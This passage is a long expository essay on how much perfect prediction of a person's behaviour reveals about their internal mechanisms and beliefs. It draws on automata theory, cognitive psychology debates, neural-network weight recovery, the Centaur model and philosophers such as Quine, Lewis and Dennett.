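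A perfect forecaster can therefore be smaller than Maria if much of what happens inside her never affects what she does, or larger if her behaviour leaves her state in doubt. In either case, its structure need not resemble hers. The infinity matters less if the forecasts only need to be approximately right. A forecaster that stopped counting at ten teas and gave coffee a probability of 0.5 from then on would lose at most 0.006 bits on any day.

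### Every program, or every conversation

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a forecaster that uses every possible program. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more. It adjusts the weights as data arrive and takes the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

Suppose Maria orders either tea or coffee each day, and the shortest program that computes the true probabilities is K bits long. Over an unlimited future, the expected total of the forecaster's squared errors is at most

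(ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35K.

If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347, so we should expect the forecast to be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 34,700 days in total. In the long run, it is nearly always close to the truth. No real computer could run this forecaster, but it is a useful ideal because the guarantee assumes nothing about Maria except that some program computes the right probabilities.

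The guarantee does not extend to finding the program that Maria herself runs. If two programs always give the same forecasts, no data can change their relative weight. Suppose that in the polynomial game, the program that adds 1 and then squares is ten bits shorter than the one that squares first. It starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight and keeps that advantage forever, even if the agent squares first. The guarantee also covers only forecasts of events that occur. Two programs could give the same forecast for every order Maria ever places but different forecasts of how she would have replied to a question that nobody asked.

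In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with even less inside it. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and the machine stores them all. Whenever someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass as an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it has the intelligence of a toaster. A similar machine that stored what Maria would say after every possible history would match her replies without containing any beliefs, desires or reasoning.

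The ε-machine merges all the pasts it can, whereas Block's machine is a table that keeps every past separate. The table is a good counterexample to the claim that perfect prediction logically requires a mind like the one predicted. But no one could build it. If a questioner picked each of 100 questions from a list of only ten, the table would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would also have no entry for a 101st question. A physical predictor must therefore compress, and representing some of what produces a person's behaviour may be one good way to compress it. Whether predictors trained on real data do this is an empirical question.

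### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate prediction requires knowing the underlying mechanism, using a case where the mechanism is known. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had never seen, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

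They then trained the model further, on a few examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already used something like Newton's law should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for formulas that would reproduce its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

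They found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid. They trained several kinds of networks on transcripts of games, and the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained the networks further to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. This grouping is coarser than causal states, because two positions can allow the same moves now and different ones later.

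In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the planetary model had missed gravity. Part of the problem was that it received positions as labels for 7,000 separate bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. They gave a new transformer coordinates instead and varied how many past positions it received. When the model received only the last two, they could read the gravitational force off its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100, this fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The model given 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points.

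This case closely resembles that of Maria's restless moods. Newton's law generated the orbits, but the better forecaster did not use it and had little reason to. A single planet going round a sun follows an exact ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found long before Newton explained it, so going beyond the ellipse would not improve a model's predictions of these orbits. It would help if the data included planets pulling on one another or a passing star disturbing them. Liu and colleagues' readings also show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

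### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, the most ambitious attempt so far to predict people across many tasks. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote them as text to create a dataset called Psych-101. They then trained Llama, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

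They trained the model on nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

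Predicting how new people will do familiar tasks is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. One experiment in Psych-101 tells people that they are sending spaceships to look for treasure. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the same problem was about magic carpets, scoring 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. It also did well at predicting choices in a game with three options, although the similar games in its training data had two. In logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur predicted responses better than Llama, but its score of 1.65 means it typically gave people's actual responses a probability of only 0.19.

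Centaur also played some of the games by itself, with its own choices fed back into it. In one game, it earned about as much as people do and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another, its runs showed the same mix of strategies as the human population. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because the model has no real person's choices to correct it if it drifts away from human behaviour.

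The strongest evidence that Centaur captures something inside people comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues tried to predict scans of people playing one of the games, and of people reading sentences, from Centaur's internal activity. Training the model on people's choices improved the match, although it had never seen any brain data. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a player's brain has to track things like which option gave a reward last time, and so does anything that predicts the player's next choice. Two systems that track the same facts will have related activity even if they use those facts quite differently. The scans make it more likely that Centaur represents some of what people represent, but they don't show whether it processes that information the way people do.

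Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argued that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Theories like ACT-R and Soar, which describe the mind as a set of interacting parts such as memory and goals, rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think that Centaur could reproduce such patterns as readily as real ones, and they cite Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), who tested examples like these. If a method could fit a species with the opposite psychology equally well, its success with humans does little to explain why human psychology is as it is.

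Orr and colleagues also pointed out that Centaur stops learning once its training ends, whereas people learn throughout an experiment. Centaur also doesn't specify how long any mental process lasts. Binz and colleagues did predict response times, but they used a separate rule, that people are slower when Centaur is less certain which option they will pick, and not Centaur's own processing. Orr and colleagues added that no one had given human participants the text-only versions of the experiments. People in the original studies often saw pictures and had to respond within a time limit, so Centaur was doing a different task from the people it predicted.

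The *Nature* paper partly answers the charge that Centaur could fit anything. In one study, people guessed the choices of either other humans or artificial players with matched statistics. Centaur got 64% right for humans and 35% for the artificial players, and the original study found the same pattern in people. So the finished model is tuned to human behaviour in particular. The objection still applies to the training method, which might have produced an equally good model of the artificial players if it had been given their data.

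The two sides are fairly close on whether prediction amounts to a theory. Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say it can guide researchers who are developing one. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the published paper claims less than the 2024 preprint did, but they deny that Centaur can lead to such a theory, because it proposes no mechanisms. This denial seems too strong. A good predictor can show researchers which predictable human choices their theories get wrong, and so where a mechanism is missing, although someone still has to propose the mechanism.

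*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that an assessment based only on outputs may rate a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one as equivalent. It argues that Centaur's proponents need to defend their assumption that performing the same function is enough, whatever machinery performs it. This is essentially Block's point. A lookup table would have scored higher than Centaur on every choice in Psych-101.

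### What text prediction rewards

The best-known argument on the other side is in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models. Yudkowsky argued that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, in reply to people who assume that a system trained on human text can't become cleverer than the humans who wrote it. He quoted the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". A model that predicts your next word as well as possible has to use whatever it can infer about what you are thinking.

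One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. With very large primes, no known method on an ordinary computer could factorise the product in a reasonable time, though the person would still only have to multiply.

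This example supports the claim that prediction can demand great ability, but not that a good predictor works like the person it predicts, since the person multiplied and the predictor has to factorise. Yudkowsky likewise thought it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, because predicting humans is a different and harder task than being human.

A commenter objected that what training rewards tells us little about what a system will learn. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. Every real predictor has limited resources and will use them where they improve its predictions most. The commenter argued that random mistakes are therefore hardly worth trying to predict, while the simplest way to predict systematic ones is often to emulate the process that produces them. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the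 idea that imitating humans limits a system to human ability, and the commenter agreed that this idea was wrong.

Representing something inside a person helps a machine most when it has to predict that person's systematic mistakes. Suppose Maria adds by hand and always leaves out the carried digit, so she gets 32 for 27 + 15 and 74 for 38 + 46. A table of her answers for every pair of two-digit numbers would need 8,100 entries. A predictor that learns the rule "add each column and drop the carry" needs only that rule, and it will also be right about sums Maria has never done. It has probably found something true about how she adds. But her written answers would be the same whether she never learned to carry or carries the digit and forgets it before she reaches the next column.

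## How much internal structure does behaviour reveal?

Maria's wrong sums fit two accounts of how she adds, but someone who could ask her anything might rule one out, for example by stopping her halfway through a sum and asking what she is holding in mind. For finite-state machines, mathematicians know exactly how much of the mechanism an ideal questioner could reconstruct in this way. Such a machine is in one state at a time, and each input moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, according to a fixed rule. Its output depends on its state.

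In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what people can learn about the inside of such a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. His best-known example works like a sealed box with a lamp and two buttons.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button A | Next state after button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

For any two of these states, some test tells them apart. For example, pressing button B separates states 1 and 3 because it lights the lamp only from state 3. But suppose the box starts in state 1 and the questioner, who has the table, wants to find out which state it started in. If she presses A first, the box goes to state 4, as it would have from state 3, and she can no longer find out whether it started in state 1 or state 3. If she presses B first, the box goes to state 3, as it would have from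 state 2, and she can no longer find out whether it started in state 1 or state 2.

She could solve the problem with two identical boxes in the same state. Pressing A on one would light its lamp and pressing B on the other would not, a combination that occurs only from state 1. With one box, she can still learn its current state, since a lit lamp always means state 4. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) mentions that physicists have used results like this as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The same difficulty arises with people. If the waiter asks Maria whether she was thinking about coffee, she will then be thinking about it, and he has no second Maria to ask a different question.

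Moore also considered a questioner who doesn't have the table. He proved that the results of any finite experiment could also have come from another machine that behaves differently in some longer experiment. For example, a box could follow the table for a million presses and then go dark forever, and no shorter test would reveal this.

This changes if the questioner knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose she knows that the box has at most four, and she can restart it from the same state whenever she likes. She then needs to try only the 64 sequences of six presses to know how it will respond to any sequence, however long. Take any two four-state boxes, which have eight states between them, and sort these states into groups by whether the lamp is on. If the boxes ever behave differently, there are at least two groups. Now split the groups further by what happens after one press, then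 two, and so on. Once an extra press splits no group, no later press will split one either. Eight states can form at most eight groups, so the splitting ends after six presses at the latest, and any difference between the boxes shows up by then. The limit therefore rules out the box that goes dark after a million presses, because it needs far more than four states to keep count.

### The smallest machine that fits

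Those 64 tests settle how the box behaves but not what is inside it. Suppose the manufacturer replaced state 4 with two states, 4a and 4b. State 1 leads to 4a, and state 3 to 4b. The lamp is on in both, and both lead to state 2. The new box has five states, and whenever the lamp is on, its state records whether it came from state 1 or state 3. Nothing it does depends on that record, so it is behaviourally equivalent to the old box.

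Calude and colleagues prove that every finite-state machine has a smallest behaviourally equivalent version, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Merging all states that would respond alike to every possible sequence of inputs produces this version. The causal states in the previous section group pasts on the same principle.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives an efficient way to find this smallest machine by asking questions. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe the two kinds it uses. In a membership query, the questioner picks a sequence of inputs and learns whether the lamp is on at the end. In an equivalence query, she proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms that it behaves correctly or gives her a sequence for which it gives the wrong output.

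Suppose the box restarts in state 1 before each question. The questioner finds that the lamp is off at the start, on after A and off after B, and that either button turns it off again. She proposes a box with two states, "off" and "on", in which only pressing A while the lamp is off turns it on. The teacher replies that the real lamp is on after BB. The state after one B must therefore differ from the starting state, because pressing B lights the lamp from the former but not the latter. She adds pressing B to her tests and proposes a box with three states. The teacher tells her that this box would light its lamp after AAA, but the real one doesn't. So the state after AA also differs from the starting state, because pressing A lights the lamp only from the starting state. Her tests can now tell four states apart.

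| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more A | Lamp after one more B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | on | off |
| A | on | off | off |
| B | off | on | on |
| AA | off | off | off |

Each row is a state. She fills in all the arrows by checking which row she reaches after each further press, and the teacher confirms her third proposal. If the real box had five states, she would have got the same table, because 4a and 4b give identical rows. The teacher would still have confirmed the four-state box, since it behaves like the real one for every sequence of presses.

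The method always makes fewer wrong proposals than the smallest machine has states. For a box with twenty states and two buttons, it needs at most 44,520 membership queries, provided that the teacher's counterexamples are no longer than 38 presses. Trying every sequence of 38 presses would take about 275 billion queries. The teacher is the main reason the method needs so many fewer. If a lamp lights only after one secret sequence of twenty presses, a questioner without a teacher might have to try all 1,048,576 sequences of that length. Maria might likewise react oddly to one particular sentence, and nobody could tell the waiter which one. A questioner can replace the teacher with random tests, but her model will then only probably be right, and only about most sequences of the kind she tested.

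Maria's mind may have more states than the smallest machine that would produce her behaviour. Nobody designed her to use as few states as possible, and spare states can be useful when parts fail. Identifying the smallest machine also doesn't tell us what its states consist of. For example, two on-off switches can store four states, and there are 24 ways to assign those states to the positions of the switches.

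Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, extended this point to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. He proved that every Turing machine has a behaviourally equivalent version whose internal states can all be distinguished by their behaviour. The proof redirects links from one state to another that behaves identically, and deletes states that no link leads to. Behaviour is defined broadly here, and includes everything on the tape and the position of the reading head at every step, which is like watching every stroke Maria writes while she does a sum. Malicki concluded that if mental states are just states of a Turing machine, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam once proposed, they can be reduced to behavioural ones. But he also says that the original machine might be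 the correct model of the mind, though showing this would take a further argument. The theorem therefore shows that a purely behavioural description of a mind's workings is always available, but not whether that description is true of any particular mind.

### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how the mind stores what people imagine. Some thought it uses something like pictures, while others thought it uses propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king".

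Some of the main evidence came from Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people a tilted letter, such as an R, and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer to answer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture of it in their heads.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could settle the dispute. A theory of this kind has a set of possible representations and three processes. E encodes a stimulus into a representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D decodes a representation into a response. Now take a rival theory with different representations, and let f translate each representation in the old theory into one in the new. The rival can use the processes

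E\* = f∘E, T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹ and D\* = D∘f⁻¹,

where ∘ means "after" and f⁻¹ translates back. Each new process undoes the translation, does what the old process did, and translates again where necessary. The translations cancel, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus S, and the rival always gives the same response. The argument requires that f never merge two representations that the old theory keeps apart, and that a computer could calculate f in both directions.

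Anderson applied this to the letters. In his version of the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns it in small steps until it is upright. Suppose each step covers 10° and takes 25 milliseconds, so that a letter tilted by 120° takes twelve steps, or 300 milliseconds. In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of propositions about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, plus one that gives the angle of the whole letter. T\* subtracts 10° from the whole letter's angle every 25 milliseconds, so it also takes twelve steps and 300 milliseconds.

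A mind with such a list could change 120 to 0 in one step, but Anderson replied that small changes to a number are no more arbitrary than small turns of a picture. This seems right, since a computer can redraw a picture at any angle without going through the angles in between. Both theories need the added assumption that the mind moves in small steps, and that assumption explains the response times.

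Hayes-Roth (1978) argued in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, and listed five fallacies. One was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Suppose a picture preserves the exact length of every line, while a description records only "long" or "short". No function can recover the lengths from the description, and the two theories predict different results if we ask people to compare two long lines. Anderson had stated the invertibility condition himself, so the example doesn't refute his theorem. But it does mean the theorem applies to fewer real disputes, because the theories psychologists propose often differ in what they leave out. Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional models deserve as much credibility as image models just because they can account for the same data.

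Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions, also thought that behaviour could distinguish between theories of internal structure. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he held that the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same outputs is "relative complexity evidence", or how much more work one task takes than another. For example, two children may both multiply correctly, but one who uses repeated addition should take far longer for 7 × 90 than for 7 × 9, whereas one who knows her tables and adds a zero should not.

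Anderson had already replied to this in his original paper, arguing that we can always adjust the rival to match the response times as well if we assume its basic operations are fast enough. He admitted that knowledge of how the brain carries out these operations might rule out such an adjustment, but said that nobody had that knowledge. He replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979) and kept his view.

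Anderson's argument still supports a fairly narrow claim, that behaviour can't decide between two theories that draw the same distinctions if their defenders may choose any processes at any speeds. But a theory that needs a new adjustment for every task becomes less believable, even if no single experiment refutes it. Anderson accepted that parsimony of this kind could help to show whether pictures and words have separate codes, though he doubted that it could show what either code is like. He also thought that efficiency mattered. A single code for everything would be more parsimonious, but an efficient system would probably have separate codes for spatial information, sequences of words and abstract facts. Neither consideration helps much without some idea of how the two are traded off in nature.

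Behaviour can also support claims that the rival theories share. The grid and the list both pass through 110°, 100° and so on, because f translates each intermediate state of one into an intermediate state of the other. In 1976, Cooper tested whether people also pass through intermediate angles. She had them imagine a shape turning, and showed them a test shape at the angle their image should have reached by then. They responded about equally fast whatever that angle was, and more slowly when the test shape was at some other angle. This is good evidence that something inside them passes through the intermediate angles, but not that it looks like a picture.

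### One at a time or all at once

Anderson also thought behaviour couldn't settle whether the mind deals with several items one after another (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits, then showed them a digit and asked whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response times, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones one at a time, and go through the whole list even after finding a match.

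James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a parallel process could produce the same times as a serial one. Suppose Maria has memorised two digits, and a comparison that gets her full attention takes 38 milliseconds on average. Suppose also that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next instant is always the same, however long it has been running. If she makes the comparisons one at a time, she needs 76 milliseconds on average. If she makes both at once with half her attention on each, each runs at half speed, but because either one could finish, the wait for the first is still 38 milliseconds on average. The other then gets her full attention and takes another 38. The total time has the same average in both processes and varies by the same amount.

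More data of this kind would not help, so psychologists looked for a different kind. In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published a method in which the experimenter makes each comparison easy or hard independently of the other. Suppose an easy comparison always takes 100 milliseconds of full attention, a hard one always takes 200, and Maria has to finish both comparisons before she can answer.

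| Process | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Both at once, independently | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Both at once, sharing attention | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |

Making a second comparison hard adds another 100 milliseconds to a serial process but no time to an independent parallel process, because the two delays overlap in the parallel case. This difference doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so the method can distinguish between two families of theories.

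The last row shows why the method only partly breaks the stalemate. If Maria splits a fixed amount of attention between the comparisons and, when one is finished, moves all of it to the other, the total work takes equally long in either case. The method rules out this possibility by assuming that making one comparison harder doesn't slow the other, which is false when they compete for attention. An experimenter can check this assumption, for example by asking people to respond as soon as either comparison is finished, but such checks also rely on assumptions.

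Townsend and Mario Fifić applied the method to memory search in 2004 and found strong evidence of serial processing in some people and parallel processing in others. The timing of the task also made a difference. There may therefore be no single answer to how "the" mind searches its memory, which had been the main question in the debate since Sternberg.

### Recovering an artificial network

Questioners have had the most success with artificial neural networks. These consist of simple units that each multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results and apply a fixed function to the total. The questioner usually knows which function the units use, and she can ask as many questions as she can pay for.

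In 1994, the mathematician Charles Fefferman proved that the outputs of a certain kind of network almost always determine everything about it, including the number of layers, the number of units and all the weights. The exceptions are some special cases and two changes that never affect the outputs, which are reordering the units in a layer and reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. The proof requires the exact output for every possible input, so it shows what can be identified in principle but doesn't provide a practical method.

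In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording described a practical way to infer a network's internal structure from its outputs when its units pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network's output is made of straight pieces that meet at corners, where some unit switches on or off. Suppose a network with a single unit gives 0, 0, 3 and 6 for the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4. A line through the last two points reaches zero at 2, so if the unit is of this kind, it switches on at 2 and the slope from there is 3. The unit could subtract 2 from its input and have its result multiplied by 3 on the way out, or it could multiply its input by 3, subtract 6 and pass on the result. No query can distinguish these two possibilities, for the same reason that Maria's choices couldn't distinguish strong liking from steady choosing. In larger networks, the corners of units in the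 first layer form straight boundaries, while those of later units bend where they cross an earlier boundary. This helps to show which layer each unit is in.

Later work made this much faster and more precise. Also in 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with about 100,000 weights using roughly three million queries. Their copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. By 2025, Carlini and other colleagues had recovered nearly a million weights from a network using only the category it assigned to each input. Both teams found the weights up to reordering and rescaling of the units. Researchers have recovered much less from commercial language models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20, but they did not recover the layers below it.

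These methods rely on knowing what kind of system is in the box. If the units had worked differently, the same four outputs could have come from a smooth curve or from a network with several units that cancel each other out. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of unit in a brain or an exact formula for any of them, and a brain's signals travel in loops as well as forwards. The methods also can't recover units that never affect the output. The proofs either exclude such units or leave them out of the copy, just as Angluin's method leaves out the difference between 4a and 4b, and a brain may have a great many arrangements like this.

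Querying Maria would also be very different from querying the network. The network gives the same answer to the same input every time, often to many decimal places, and a researcher can change one input by a tiny amount to find a corner. Maria answers in words or choices, her answers would vary from day to day, and nobody can adjust what reaches her brain nearly as precisely. At one question every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day, three million questions would take her about seventeen months, and unlike the network, she would remember the earlier ones.

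## Can beliefs and desires be read from behaviour?

A complete diagram of Maria's internal states and the links between them would not show what those states are about. Suppose Maria has an exact double who goes to an identical café in another city, and both think "this place closes at six". Their mechanisms are the same, but each is thinking about her own café. If Maria's café closes at six and her double's closes at seven, only Maria is right. People can also share a belief without sharing a mechanism. Maria and her neighbour may both believe that coffee ruins sleep, but store and use that belief quite differently. Working out the content of a belief or desire is therefore a separate problem from working out the mechanism. Philosophers have asked whether unlimited evidence would be enough to determine that content.

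### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" whenever an animal appears. The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why this doesn't settle what the word refers to. Another translator might guess "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, so every yes and no fits both guesses. The first translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But she would first have to translate "the same", and the other translator can translate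 that phrase as "part of the same animal as", so the answers still fit his guess.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not that the translator needs better evidence. He thought that a question has an answer only if the physical facts settle it, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are how speakers are disposed to behave. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that he was wrong to leave out facts about the brain.

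Quine's student Donald Davidson pointed out that meaning and belief depend on each other. Suppose the waiter hands a cup of tea to a customer whose language he doesn't know, and she says a single word. If the word means "tea", she has a true belief about the cup, and if it means "coffee", she has a false one. The waiter can't tell which from the word alone. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. The interpreter does this by following a principle of charity, preferring interpretations that make the speaker mostly consistent and mostly right. If the customer says the same word every time she gets tea, a charitable interpreter would translate it as "tea". The principle doesn't help with the rabbit, because the speaker is right under both translations. Davidson accepted that some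 indeterminacy would always remain.

### Lewis's mighty knower

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter far more evidence. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of every particle in him, and which of these facts depend on which. From this we have to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis spoke of a "mighty knower" who could do this, but only to dramatise his real question, "how do the facts determine these facts?"

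He answered with six principles. Four concern language, for example that the sentences Karl is disposed to say should normally express his beliefs. The other two apply even to someone who says nothing. One of these, the rationalization principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose Maria values the taste of coffee at 3, tea at 1 and a sleepless night at −5, and thinks coffee has an 80% chance of keeping her awake. Coffee is then worth 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 to her, so she orders tea. But she would also order tea if she valued the taste of coffee at 1 and thought the chance was only 10%, since coffee would then be worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

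Lewis's principle of charity helps to choose between these accounts. In his version, we should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, even if they differ from our own, and desires that come from roughly the same basic values as ours. If Maria has slept badly after four of her last five late coffees, the principle supports the 80% account. Lewis allowed for exceptions, since a different upbringing could have taught Karl to like raw eel.

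Lewis held that these principles are part of our ordinary concepts of belief and desire. A person's beliefs and desires are whatever states fit the principles well enough, and if two accounts of Karl fit equally well, his mind is indeterminate where they differ. Lewis assumed that two people could not be exactly alike physically and still differ in what they believe, so his mighty knower, who has all the physical facts about Karl, lacks no fact that bears on Karl's beliefs. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) says that Lewis had posed the problem too individualistically, and that his question would be the right question only if Karl were a unique being. On this later view, what Karl believes may depend partly on facts about other people.

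### The Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who have all of Lewis's physical facts and can predict everything people do by following particles. They never take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, they look at Wall Street and see only swarms of particles, but they can predict days in advance which ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average.

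*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett introduced the Martians to state an objection to his own theory. He held that something has beliefs only if the intentional stance is needed to predict it well. A lectern has none, because although we can say that it "wants" to stay where it is, we can predict it just as well from physics. But the Martians can predict people just as well from physics too, so whether we have beliefs seems to depend on who is predicting us.

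Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A broker can place an order by speaking, by typing or by asking a colleague to do it. The particles move differently in each case, but the market reacts in the same way. Martians who followed only the movements that occurred would not notice that the others would have had the same effect. Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, part of which appears in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*. Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say that he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human, who hears only her side of the conversation, predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by tracing an enormous number of particles, and he can't explain how the human did it with so little information.

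However, the Martians could discover the pattern without any new data by replacing the phone call with a typed message in their calculations and seeing that the market does the same thing. The thought experiment shows that perfect prediction doesn't automatically include knowledge of beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could never acquire that knowledge.

It is less clear what the machine would be discovering. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and in *Real Patterns* he noted that some critics thought these were obviously useful fictions, while others thought they were obviously real. Suppose that two accounts of Maria's beliefs fit everything she would ever do, and fit it equally well. For Quine and Dennett, there is no deeper fact about which account is correct. Lewis would agree if his principles also favoured neither account. On these views, a machine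 that reported the tie would know all there is to know about her beliefs. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that believing something involves having a sentence-like representation in the brain. If he was right, one of the accounts may match what is stored in Maria's brain, and a machine with access only to her behaviour could miss that fact.

### The woman who always takes the cake

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from her behaviour alone, without assumptions about how rational she is. The paper described a person as a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns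 those values into choices.

Suppose Maria's café offers a free slice of cake with every drink, and one customer, Elena, always takes it. At least three accounts of her beliefs and desires fit this behaviour.

| Account | Value of taking cake | Value of leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values more |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option she values less |
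| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever its value |

The price someone pays for cake doesn't show whether she likes it. Suppose Elena buys cake when it costs €3 but not when it costs €5. A rational cake-lover who valued a euro at 1 and the cake at 4 would do this, but so would a perfectly irrational cake-hater who valued a euro at −1 and the cake at −4, and always picked the worse option. At €3, having the cake (−4) is worse than keeping the money (−3), so she buys it. At €5, keeping the money (−5) is worse, so she keeps it. Asking Elena doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says she loves cake, she could be an irrational cake-hater giving the answer she least wants to give.

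Any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, since we can always suppose a planner that ignores the preferences and produces the behaviour anyway. This matters for a machine meant to help people. Suppose a robot has to decide whether to serve Elena cake, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. If it serves cake with probability q, its expected loss is 1 − q if she loves cake and q if she hates it. One of these is always at least a half. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, some possible preferences make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

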